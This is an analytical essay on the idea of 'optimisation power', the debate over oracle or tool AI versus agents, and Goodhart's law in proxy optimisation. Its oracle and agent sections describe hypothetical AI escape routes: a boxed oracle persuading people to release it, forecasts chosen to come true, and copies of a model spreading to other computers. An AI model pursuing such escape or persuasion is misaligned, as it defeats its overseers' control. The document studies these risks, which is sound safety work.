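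Natural selection works in many domains, but its trials use up vast numbers of real organisms. Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He had heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a machine's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input, and he thought this treated the resources a machine uses as if they were results.

He did not say how to count domains, or how to combine computing time, energy and money into one figure to divide by. Only the "optimisation" part of the definition has a formula, and that formula has its own problems.

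### The choice of baseline

The twelve round trips of the delivery van show how much the score depends on the baseline. One baseline is a driver who visits the customers in random order, which makes all twelve routes equally likely. Another is a driver who goes round the outside of the rectangle with one detour to customer M, and so picks at random from only four routes, of 78, 82, 90 and 90 km.

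| Route found | Bits compared with the random driver | Bits compared with the sensible driver |
|---|---|---|
| 78 km | 3.6 | 2 |
| 82 km | 2.6 | 1 |
| 90 km | 1 | 0 |

Neither driver is the correct one. Yudkowsky noticed that people make a similar choice when they judge machines. They give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would never find it, so some conclude that AI has made no progress.

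Enlarging the space of outcomes also raises the score. In June 2012, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the example of a program whose goal is to print the smallest whole number it can. The program prints 0. This scores about 33 bits if the printer can handle ten digits and about 66 if the printer can handle twenty, although the decision is no harder.

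*Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (Altair, 2012) asks what it means for an optimiser to be absent. Its matter might disappear, or remain but do nothing, or the optimiser might never have existed. An answer is easier to imagine for an AI in a sealed box than for natural selection or a forest fire. A commenter suggested replacing an AI's output with random noise. If the AI acts on the world only through a one-gigabit-per-second connection, this baseline would treat all 2^1,000,000,000 signals it could send in a second as equally likely. One advantage is that this separates skill from physical strength, so a paralysed person would not score lower for being unable to raise an arm.

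Altair objected that random output can do much more harm than no output. A parked car with no driver stays where it is, but it will hit things if its controls move at random. If random output is the baseline, even staying parked would count as an achievement.

A controlled experiment can sometimes supply the baseline. A researcher can leave a messy room alone for an hour, recreate the same mess, put a cleaning robot in it and compare the results. Nobody can do this for natural selection on Earth, or for a superintelligence that has already changed the world. Armstrong noticed that the comparison is awkward even as a thought experiment, because a world that contains the machine is never identical to one that doesn't. Someone therefore has to decide which differences to ignore.

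### How much better one outcome is than another

The measure uses only the order of the outcomes. In the van example, two routes tie for third place at 83.8 km and score 1.6 bits each against the random driver. Switching from either of them to the 82 km route saves 1.8 km and adds one bit, while switching from 82 km to 78 km saves 4 km and also adds one bit.

Armstrong had raised this problem in May 2012, in *How to measure optimisation power*. He imagined an AI whose solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human one but is only slightly better, and remarked that such an AI "is not one to fear". One reader replied that the improvement is small because of the problem, not the AI. If half of all solutions are already worth 99% of the maximum, another hundred bits can't improve the result much. The reader was right, but anyone worried about powerful AI also needs to know whether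 the problems that matter are like this, which they can't learn from the number of bits.

Average bits are also a poor guide to which plan a capable planner would choose when results are uncertain, as they are for nearly all real plans. Armstrong considered eight equally likely outcomes worth 0 to 7. Getting the 6 scores 2 bits, and a coin toss between the 4 (1 bit) and the 7 (3 bits) also averages 2 bits. If the best outcome were worth ten trillion instead of 7, the coin toss would be far better than a certain 6, but both would still score 2 bits.

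### Skill, wealth and luck

Hanson's point about wealth was correct. In Armstrong's example, an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. Armstrong didn't count this as a fault, since he wanted to know how powerful a system is in its own circumstances. That may be the right question for a risk argument, but a high score can then come from wealth as easily as from good planning.

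The score can also come from luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million has hit a 23-bit target without any skill. Averaging over many repetitions removes most of this effect, but not all. A process that picks at random from a long ranked list still averages about 1.4 bits, because lucky picks score high and unlucky ones never score below zero.

Bits also don't measure how hard a problem is. A reader of Armstrong's post compared two tasks for a computer. In the first, it gets two numbers and must find what to add to the first to get the second, which a pocket calculator can do by subtraction. In the second, it gets a long logical formula and must choose which of its statements are true and which are false so that the whole formula is true. Nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every formula. The two tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely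 to solve either one, in which case both solutions earn the same number of bits. But a machine that could quickly solve every case of the second task would be vastly more capable than a calculator.

Another reader asked Yudkowsky about a program that must output ten million binary digits with no two neighbours alike. Only two sequences qualify, so a few lines of code score 9,999,999 bits. A program that must output a pleasant song of the same length scores fewer, because far more sequences qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program for it. A mind that could only try sequences and learn whether each had passed would find it harder than the song. He concluded that "impressiveness" is a more complicated notion than optimisation power and depends on how humans search. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of target size,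 but Yudkowsky thereby concedes that people mean something else by ability.

### Knowing what the process wants

All of these calculations require a preference ordering. Any exact sequence of 30 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so getting it would count as 30 bits of optimisation if a mind had wanted exactly that sequence. In a discussion of his draft *Introduction to optimization* (2023), Altair described how a system can be made to look like a strong optimiser by declaring whatever path it followed to be its preference ordering. He considered the problem important but solved.

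Yudkowsky's own answer was to include the cost of describing the goal. Specifying the wanted coin sequence takes 30 bits, so the supposed mind explains nothing that a plain list of the tosses doesn't. By contrast, "this player tries to checkmate its opponent" takes a few words and helps to predict how thousands of games will end. There must also be no simpler explanation. If a coin always lands heads, it is enough to say so, without adding that the coin wants to. He thought that talk of optimisation is most useful when we can predict where a system will end up but not the steps it will take, even after we disturb it. (Alex Flint later made recovery from disturbance part of a definition.)

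Yudkowsky also claimed that a highly optimised outcome is strong evidence that an optimiser was at work. A commenter argued that this was a statistical mistake. Suppose we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe a 10-bit result. Without an optimiser, a result at least this good has only a 1 in 1,024 chance, but with an optimiser, a result this weak would be impossible. The observation is therefore evidence against an optimiser. To use bits as evidence, we also need to know what the suspected optimiser would probably have achieved.

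### Attempted repairs

Most of the proposed repairs replace the ranking with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that better gambles have a higher average. That average, weighted by probability, is *expected utility* (EU). Altair wanted a score that is positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls, and he wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth. His tentative formula was

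rate of change of EU ÷ |EU|

Utility has no natural zero, so the score depends on where zero is set. Suppose expected utility is 10 and rising by 1 an hour, which gives a score of 0.1. Adding 90 to the utility of every outcome changes no preferences but lowers the score to 0.01. Altair suggested that zero might correspond to having no resources, since nothing can act without them. He also disliked the formula's absolute value, which seemed arbitrary to him.

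*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post by mattmacdermott and a co-author, compares several options. It takes Claude Shannon's theory of information as its model, since Shannon turned a vague notion into a quantity that people can measure in bits in any context. Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the possible results of an action, becomes

Σ pₐ(x) × [−log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)]

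where *pₐ(x)* is the probability of outcome *x* if the system takes action *a*, and *P* is the baseline. To bring in the size of improvements, the post then asks what fraction of the baseline's expected utility, counted upwards from the worst possible outcome *w*, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved:

−log₂ [Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) for outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) for all outcomes y]

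This score no longer depends on the zero or the units of utility, but it depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10. Achieving the best scores 0.93 bits. Adding an outcome worth −1,000, with no chance of occurring, raises the score to 1.58. Additions like this move the score up towards Yudkowsky's original value, although the post asserts that they can make it arbitrarily low. An impossible event shouldn't change the score in either direction.

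The formula also fails on the example that motivated it. According to the post, the second-best of three outcomes should score higher when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is nearly as bad as the worst. The formula gives it zero in both cases, because the worst outcome adds nothing to either sum.

The post's other candidate comes from the researcher John Wentworth, who showed how to turn a utility function into a probability distribution:

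q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Σ 2^u(y)

An action with higher expected utility then produces outcomes that take fewer bits to describe in a code designed for *q*. This equivalence is exact, but it doesn't provide a new measure. If one action has 2 more units of expected utility than another, its outcomes take 2 fewer bits to describe. Doubling every utility, which again changes no preference, increases the difference to 4 bits.

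In August 2023 a sequel listed six mathematical conditions for a good measure. For example, the score should not change with the units of utility, and it should be zero when expected utility stays the same. The sequel proved that any measure meeting all six is just expected utility on some rescaled version of the original scale, with zero set at the baseline. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, suggested giving up the condition that the score of a gamble be the average of the scores of its parts. For an improvement, his score is

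the smallest D(p ‖ p′) among all distributions p′ with at least the expected utility achieved

Here *p* is the baseline, and *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The score is meant to count only the smallest disturbance that would have achieved the result, so wasted effort adds nothing. For someone who wants heads, raising the chance of heads from 50% to 75% scores about 0.2 bits. Forcing heads with certainty scores infinitely many bits, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives 1.

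Altair went on to found the research group Dovetail, whose *Order-theoretic optimization* returns to rankings. A ranking of states is enough to tell whether a system is moving towards better ones, but comparing how strongly two systems optimise usually requires more information, such as a probability for each state or a utility function. Dovetail's guide *Optimization* reserves "optimisation power" for optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. A system that reaches a 20-bit target in a minute has more power in this sense than one that takes a year, although Yudkowsky's 2008 formula gives both 20 bits.

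### The debate about self-improvement

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog, mainly about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Yudkowsky treated the history of life as a history of optimisation. He distinguished the object level, meaning the things a process improves, from the meta level, meaning the structure of the process itself. On the object level, natural selection produced dinosaurs, butterflies and cats, but the way it worked changed only rarely, as when sexual recombination arose. Humans used their brains to invent farming and science but could not redesign the brains themselves. An AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would be optimising the source of its optimisation power.

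A toy model shows what difference this could make. If outside engineers supply a steady effort, a system's ability might rise by the same amount each year. If the system itself supplies the effort, in proportion to its ability, its ability grows exponentially. But if improvements also become harder to find in proportion to ability, the two effects cancel and growth is steady again, so self-improvement alone doesn't imply an explosion.

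Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve one another until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. But the team didn't become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed if UberTool would not.

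Yudkowsky replied that the cases differ in "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work or changes its own structure. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and did not see why AIs would build on earlier gains more effectively than human teams with tools. I think Engelbart is a weak precedent, because his tools left the thinking to people, whereas the AI in question would do the thinking itself. But this difference doesn't show how quickly the improvements would come.

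The two had already disagreed about measurement a few weeks earlier. Hanson thought that dividing optimisation power by "resources" made little sense. He wanted a production function, which describes how output depends on each input, so that one could ask how much output rises when a particular input does. Yudkowsky objected that economists can leave prices to the market, but the designer of an AI has to build something that can itself judge the value of a hypothesis or a new drug. He also argued that an AI might reach its goals without the intermediate products economists measure. Both objections have force, because measuring in bits avoids the need for prices but doesn't show how much a faster computer or a better algorithm would add.

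The term stayed in use without becoming much clearer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the rate of improvement equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance (resistance to further improvement). *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) argues that Bostrom never defines optimisation power independently of the other two terms, and that Yudkowsky's formula can't be used to track the pace of AI development. Yudkowsky's bits measure how improbable a result is, so they cannot simply be put into Bostrom's equation, where optimisation power means the effort going into a system's design.

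Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) came closer to Hanson's way of framing the question. Its key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind gets at thinking when it uses its thinking to improve itself. Yudkowsky proposes that each side write down its return curves and state which of them are already ruled out by historical evidence.

### Bits in an argument about risk

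The measure defines "hitting a small target" without requiring any resemblance to a human mind. It also allows fair comparison of two systems that do the same task from the same baseline. Asked in 2014 about its role in arguments about AI risk, Armstrong answered that optimisation power was a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", if "not taken too literally".

No threshold in bits separates dangerous systems from harmless ones. The program that prints alternating digits is harmless but scores almost ten million bits. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined an AI whose only goal is to prevent a particular coin from landing heads on its next toss. Success would score about 1 bit, but the AI might vaporise the coin and then surround the sun with solar collectors to power an endless search for evidence that the coin still exists. The formula measures only how highly the AI ranks the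 result, so it misses the danger in what the AI does to pursue its goal.

Armstrong considered measuring how small a target a system can hit while people are trying to stop it. Deep Blue's 200 bits would fall to zero if somebody unplugged it. He saw that this measure would still give a low score to a very powerful system with a nearly unachievable goal, so he suggested measuring the difference between a system's scores with and without opposition. Estimating either score would require knowing what actions the system can take and whether it can anticipate its opponents, neither of which is included in the formula for optimisation power.

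## 2008 to 2026: Whether strong optimisation needs an agent

Hay's stamp collecting device is dangerous because it sends the messages it selects. If it only printed them, a person could read them and decline to send anything. People have long proposed building powerful AI that finds good answers but leaves action to humans. One version is *oracle AI*, a name that LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits to Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Another version is *tool AI*, which works out which option scores best and displays it for a person to use or ignore.

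### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI in his long critique *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, published in May 2012. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument for tool AI. His example is Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and shows the user the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into driving a particular way.

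Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that share their first step:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would maximise a quantity P, given a data set D | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user this action, its likely effects and other actions that score well | Carry out the action |

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which version of step 2 to write. Karnofsky thought they could separate them in nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson, for example, competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead list its top answers with a score for each. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank a bad answer first, but its instructions don't include maximising P in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He suspected, though without high confidence, that intelligence always involves scoring possible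 actions before taking any of them.

He contrasted this with the oracles he had seen people discuss, which were usually hostile agents locked in a box. A tool would not need a box because it would have no motives to contain.

Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. A tool's calculation treats its data, D, as fixed, so if it needs more data it can recommend collecting them and explain why. If its makers want it to improve itself, they can let it do so for a set number of rounds and then stop with a better tool. They could also use a tool to study the goals they were considering for an agent and see what the agent would do before they built it.

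In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI had to be a single system. He objected that studies of superintelligence usually assumed a mind inside a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He started instead from what AI systems do, which is perform tasks, or "provide services" in his terms.

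*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler 2019), a set of slides, presents the argument as a series of questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks, so developers can automate more and more of it. The automated services then help produce better services, including better research services. The eventual result is "comprehensive AI services", a range of systems wide enough to do almost anything people want done. If a customer needs something new, the development services produce a system that does it. Drexler therefore argues that automated service development itself amounts to general intelligence, even if no single service can do everything.

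A delivery firm might buy one service to forecast traffic, another to plan routes and another to design a warehouse. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* describes a future Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and their puns better than any human translator, but still only translates and doesn't even want to become better at it.

Drexler accepts that people may build agents, but EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes his view that they are "a class of service-providing products" and not necessary to drive progress. His account is a serious alternative to an intelligence explosion inside one machine. In it, improvement can speed up without any system having a stake in its own survival. But services suit customers who know which tasks they want done. Someone who wants more money, by whatever means, might prefer a single agent that finds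 the tasks itself.

### Why answering takes optimisation

Yudkowsky had addressed part of this in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He was replying to people who said that a machine which only answered questions wouldn't need goals. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A hard question has far more wrong answers than right ones.
2. A machine that reliably finds right answers therefore hits a small target, which a random arrangement of its memory would almost never do.
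3. To hit that target, it must choose what information to gather, how to interpret it and which methods to try. To become superintelligent, it must also choose how to improve its own code.
4. It needs a goal to make those choices. The goal is to answer questions, and it gives rise to subgoals such as acquiring information.
5. A very powerful optimiser that doesn't share human values is dangerous, even if it only "wants to answer questions".

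Yudkowsky thought people overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" is not aware of wanting anything, but the answer depended on a brain, a watch, the money that bought the watch and the skill of turning one's head to look at it.

The first two steps are sound, but they don't show where the optimisation takes place. A printed telephone directory picks out one seven-digit number from ten million possibilities, a 23-bit target, without making any choices, because the people who compiled it did the work beforehand. An oracle can't look up an answer that nobody has found yet, so it has to search for one after it receives the question. Step 3 is therefore reasonable for the oracles people most want, though a fixed search method may leave the machine few choices to make.

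### Subtasks and goals

Step 4 is harder to defend. One reader of the essay objected that such a machine has subtasks, and that calling them subgoals makes them sound like more than that. A toaster toasts bread because it can't do anything else, not because someone built a general problem-solver and gave it the goal of making toast. A search engine is far more complicated, but it is also a special-purpose system. The reader concluded that whether a system has goals depends on how it works inside, so good answers alone can't show whether it has any.

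The delivery program could have a subtask of this kind. If a programmer made it try the longest legs of the route first, it would choose how to use its computing time, but it would still compare only routes.

In a more alarming example from LessWrong, an oracle turns all the matter outside its box into computers so that it can answer more accurately. To do this, the oracle must have options that affect the outside world, and it must rank them by how much they would improve its answers. Step 4 takes both conditions for granted. A machine can search very hard for answers without meeting either condition, and one that meets both is an agent whose goal concerns answers.

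No designer can remove every outside option, however, because an oracle's answer is itself an action. Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle whether a bank will fail this month and prints whatever it says. With invented numbers, the possibilities might look like this:

| What the newspaper prints | Chance that the bank fails | Chance that the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | no forecast |
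| "The bank will survive" | 10% | 90% |
| "The bank will fail" | 95% | 95% |

An oracle that considers only what would happen if nobody read its answer will forecast that the bank survives. If an oracle instead picks the forecast most likely to come true once printed, it will forecast failure. Customers will then rush to withdraw their money and the bank will probably collapse, even though this oracle, like the first, does nothing except answer the question.

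Researchers have proposed deliberately building the safer kind, called a "counterfactual oracle", which chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. But a firm that trained an oracle by checking whether its printed forecasts came true might get the other kind by accident. The reader's objection therefore shows that step 4 isn't true of every possible oracle, but designers still have to stop the search from exploiting the effects of its answers.

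Forbidding the machine to affect the world except through proper answers won't solve this problem. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky considers a rule that gives any other effect infinite negative utility. The machine can't obey it, because thinking moves electrons through its circuits and the gravity of its spinning hard drive moves nearby objects very slightly. Every option would score minus infinity, so the rule would give the machine no way to choose between them.

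This is a good objection to that rule, but Karnofsky's tool has no such rule. Karnofsky quoted Yudkowsky's argument about answering questions and complained that it did not address the comparison to ordinary software. Yudkowsky thought that someone could build an oracle, but that making it answer questions as its programmers intended would be a large technical problem.

### Checking the answers

Tool AI is safe only if people can judge what it shows them. Drivers can judge a suggested route fairly well, but Yudkowsky, answering Karnofsky later in 2012, pointed out that judging gets much harder as problems become more difficult. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of continuations. If an advanced tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no biologist can tell by reading the sequence how the protein will fold. The tool's makers could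 require it to give only plans that people understand, but then they would have to define understanding, and a plan that merely seems clear might meet the definition.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* recounts two of Bostrom's suggestions. One is to use oracles for problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. The other is to verify a random sample of answers with more effort. Sampling works well against common errors. If 1% of a tool's answers are bad, a random sample of 300 will include at least one bad answer about 95% of the time. But if one answer in a million is disastrous, the same sample has only about a 0.03% chance of including one.

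Gwern also reports Armstrong's worry that a summary may leave out a drawback people would care about, or present a plan in the most attractive way. No summary can mention everything, so a tool needs some information about what people value to select what to include. If it recommends a cheaper delivery schedule, it should mention that the schedule will exhaust the drivers, but it can leave out that the vans will pass more lamp posts. Users may also check the tool less as they come to trust it.

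According to LessWrong's summary, *Thinking inside the box* nevertheless cautiously concludes that oracles are probably safer than AIs free to act. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives reasons to prefer oracles even though they might persuade people to let them out. Keeping an oracle away from factories and machinery is worthwhile because it removes many ways of escaping, even if the oracle could still persuade someone to release it.

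The companion paper also argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper says the difference between Hitler and Gandhi "is not relevant for safe OAI" (oracle AI). A description of a safe oracle can leave out such differences, which makes it much shorter, and the paper suggests that general safe AI is therefore many orders of magnitude harder.

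That estimate is too confident, because people may agree on a short description and still be unable to build a machine that fits it. The word "accurately" also doesn't specify which true things to mention. Yudkowsky had noted that any oracle able to answer the question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" must already have solved the whole problem of Friendly AI. The argument works better for narrower oracles. A system that predicts how proteins fold doesn't need to make moral judgements, and laboratory tests can often show whether its predictions were right.

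### Plans without an agent

Veedrac (2022) argues in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* that even an honest answer from a system with no goals can be dangerous to act on. The essay imagines a very capable language model that has no wants and no memory between uses, and can think for the equivalent of only about ten seconds at a time. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The owner then asks for a better way.

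This time the model writes a short program that prompts the same model for a list of ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code. The model doesn't need a secret plan to give this answer. It has learned to give good answers and has some knowledge of what language models can do, and a program that tries many ideas at once might well get more paperclips.

In the story, the owner reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what could have happened if it had run. The program might have crashed, or placed a lot of unwanted orders. Or one copy of the model might have detected that the copies were badly coordinated and written code to keep track of time and results. Further copies could improve that code and spread to other computers, until one well-organised group shut down the rest. The result would be an agent pursuing paperclips, although the original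 model had no such goal.

A rule against the model calling itself would not help much, because it could suggest using a different model. Veedrac argues that ability at general tasks brings dangerous options within reach, and that agents are simply very effective options. Even a model that only gives advice might help its owner invent a self-replicating factory, which somebody could later turn into a weapon with a short message. It might also help improve ordinary computers so much that another group could easily build a dangerous AI.

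These last two cases would be just as dangerous if human scientists had made the discoveries. The reader who distinguished subtasks from subgoals similarly compared an oracle in one room to a team of scientists in another. Both might give the same answers to the same questions, and society would be responsible for how it used them. But unlike a search that ranks proteins only by whether they cure a disease, scientists usually care whether their work kills people, so they may notice a harmful side effect nobody asked about and refuse to hand over the result.

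The step from the short program to the coordinated group of copies is speculation, since every stage has to work and Veedrac acknowledges that the code might fail. A comment on the Alignment Forum copy of Veedrac's essay rejects the idea that agency is independent of optimisation power, calling it false on any reasonable definition of the two. The story also suggests that agency matters a great deal, because the owner stays safe by not running the program, and a capable agent might have tried to get him to run it. A wiki page called *Agents are dangerous* adds that an agent with general-purpose search can optimise anything its model of the world covers. The essay does establish the narrower point that a system without goals can give its user a plan for building an agent.

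### The pressure to let tools act

Even if tools are safer than agents, Gwern thinks people won't choose to build only tools, because agents will do more for their owners. People who use Google Maps want to get somewhere, and would be happy not to drive. A trader who has to read a recommendation before acting on it may miss the opportunity.

A formula known as Amdahl's law shows how much a human can slow a system down. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time taken by each decision, and a faster computer speeds up the rest by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by

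1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes. Making the computer's half ten times faster makes the whole system about 1.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast computer could only double the system's speed, while a rival with no human in the loop could keep getting faster.

Human approval can eventually make the results worse as well. In advanced chess, people play with help from computer programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the play, and people chose among the suggested moves. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

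Gwern also argues that the power to act makes a system better at finding answers, because it can choose which data to collect, how long to think and when to use other software. Suppose a route program is unsure whether two roads are open, and only one of them could change the best route. A system that can request traffic reports will check that road and ignore the other, while a tool limited to an old map has to guess. Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof: an agent can always choose to only communicate, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

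As Gwern points out, the proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when its actions help. It also measures only performance on the task. A firm might reasonably accept slower decisions to reduce the chance of disaster, and Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents. A tool could also recommend the traffic check to a person, though this would add a delay.

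Karnofsky had already considered a race in which people build agents to gain power before their rivals do. He thought anyone so reckless would probably ignore the Singularity Institute's safety theories too, since using them would slow the project down. He therefore thought the right response was security measures to stop such people. That is a reasonable reply to the Institute's plans, but it treats the builders as unusually greedy. Ordinary companies also sell software that acts without asking. Yudkowsky's examples were a car that applies stability control and a computer that reallocates its own memory, where asking permission each time would be useless or worse.

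### From chat to agents

Language models came close to a real test of this debate. They began as text predictors, and OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, continued whatever passage a user typed in. ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and answered questions in conversation, so it looked much like an oracle, though it was far from superintelligent. Gwern had regarded the danger of planning inside a tool as mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

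Turning such a model into an agent takes little extra software. A program gives the model a task and a list of commands it may use, such as opening a web page or running code. The model writes a command, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then uses the updated text to write the next command. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. In Karnofsky's terms, the program replaces the step that displays an action with one that carries it out. In 2025 and 2026, companies and individuals were widely running language models this way. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could use a web browser, and Anthropic's Claude Code, released the following month, could edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer.

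This history supports Gwern's prediction about demand. Tools that could act were useful enough that developers built them and customers adopted them, even though many people had warned about the risks. The history gives weaker support to his claim that agency makes systems more intelligent, because language models acquired much of their general ability by predicting text that people had already written.

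Karnofsky was right that a system could answer questions on a huge range of subjects before anyone gave it the means to act. Chat systems count against any version of Yudkowsky's argument in which every good question-answerer must try to acquire resources. They don't test his main claim, which was about an oracle powerful enough to improve its own code far beyond human ability. Karnofsky offered the ease of separating answering from acting as a reason for optimism, but it also makes it easy for someone else to recombine them.

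Drexler's forecast was fairly accurate. Much as he expected, companies sell agents as products for particular tasks, such as programming or research. Four years after his report, he judged that its abstract model fitted the new systems quite well, though he admitted that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. A single language model can translate, write software and plan a journey, so a firm can buy many services that all depend on the same general system.

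The people who use these agents still decide how much to supervise them. A programmer can often choose between approving each command and letting the agent carry on alone. The user can then switch the system between tool and agent by changing a setting.

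## 2015 to 2026: What happens when an imperfect target is pursued harder

Whether a system acts by itself or only gives advice, its designers have to give it a target, and the target is nearly always a proxy. A proxy that works well under weak optimisation can work badly under strong optimisation. In the delivery firm example, the clerk mistyped the length of a long mountain track as zero. Suppose the van has 1,000 possible routes, and the one that looks shortest uses that track. A program that compares ten random routes has only a 1% chance of considering the bad one, but a program that compares all 1,000 will choose it every time. Comparing more routes shortens the firm's trips up to a point, after which it mainly makes the program more likely to choose the mountain track.

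This is Goodhart's law again. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from Hanoi under French rule, where officials who wanted fewer rats paid a bounty for each tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

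### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together:

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score partly reflects error | A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets some tall people who play badly |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur where the usual relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings stop tracking the damage |
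| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing what it stood for | A teacher raises her pupils' grades, but they have learned nothing more |
| Adversarial | Others exploit the measure for their own ends | Officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras |

These mechanisms differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Then

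expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, an option that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2, while one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3, so harder selection still helps. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional error the easiest form to beat, because a careful statistician can correct for it. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because a system's behaviour may change sharply, with little or no warning, once optimisation takes it outside familiar conditions.

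El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation of the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. A critic of the four-way scheme, in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, doubts that Goodhart was describing the regressional form at all and finds the adversarial category too broad to be much use. The doubt about regression matters here because an argument about danger depends on cases in which results get worse, and ordinary regression only makes them fall short of the forecast.

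### Leaving out part of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses one such case, which addresses the premise that most targets omit much of what people care about. The paper describes the world as a list of attributes, all of which people want more of. A machine's proxy covers only some of them. Physical limits force trade-offs among the attributes, and the machine keeps improving its proxy for as long as it can.

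Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. They can measure revenue easily, engagement quality and diversity only with effort and expense, and well-being hardly at all. They put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. With an invented starting point, optimisation might go like this:

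| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first step helps everyone. The last one raises the proxy by 0.14 and costs almost 1.9 in total value.

The damage stops there only because pushing diversity and well-being below zero would not free any more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers worlds in which it would. In those worlds, optimising any fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes total value below any level one cares to name, whatever algorithm the machine uses. The theorem has several conditions:

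- Lowering any attribute always makes room to raise another.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute matters less, or costs more to increase, the more of it there already is.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.
- The machine pursues the proxy to its limit, and nobody changes the proxy along the way.

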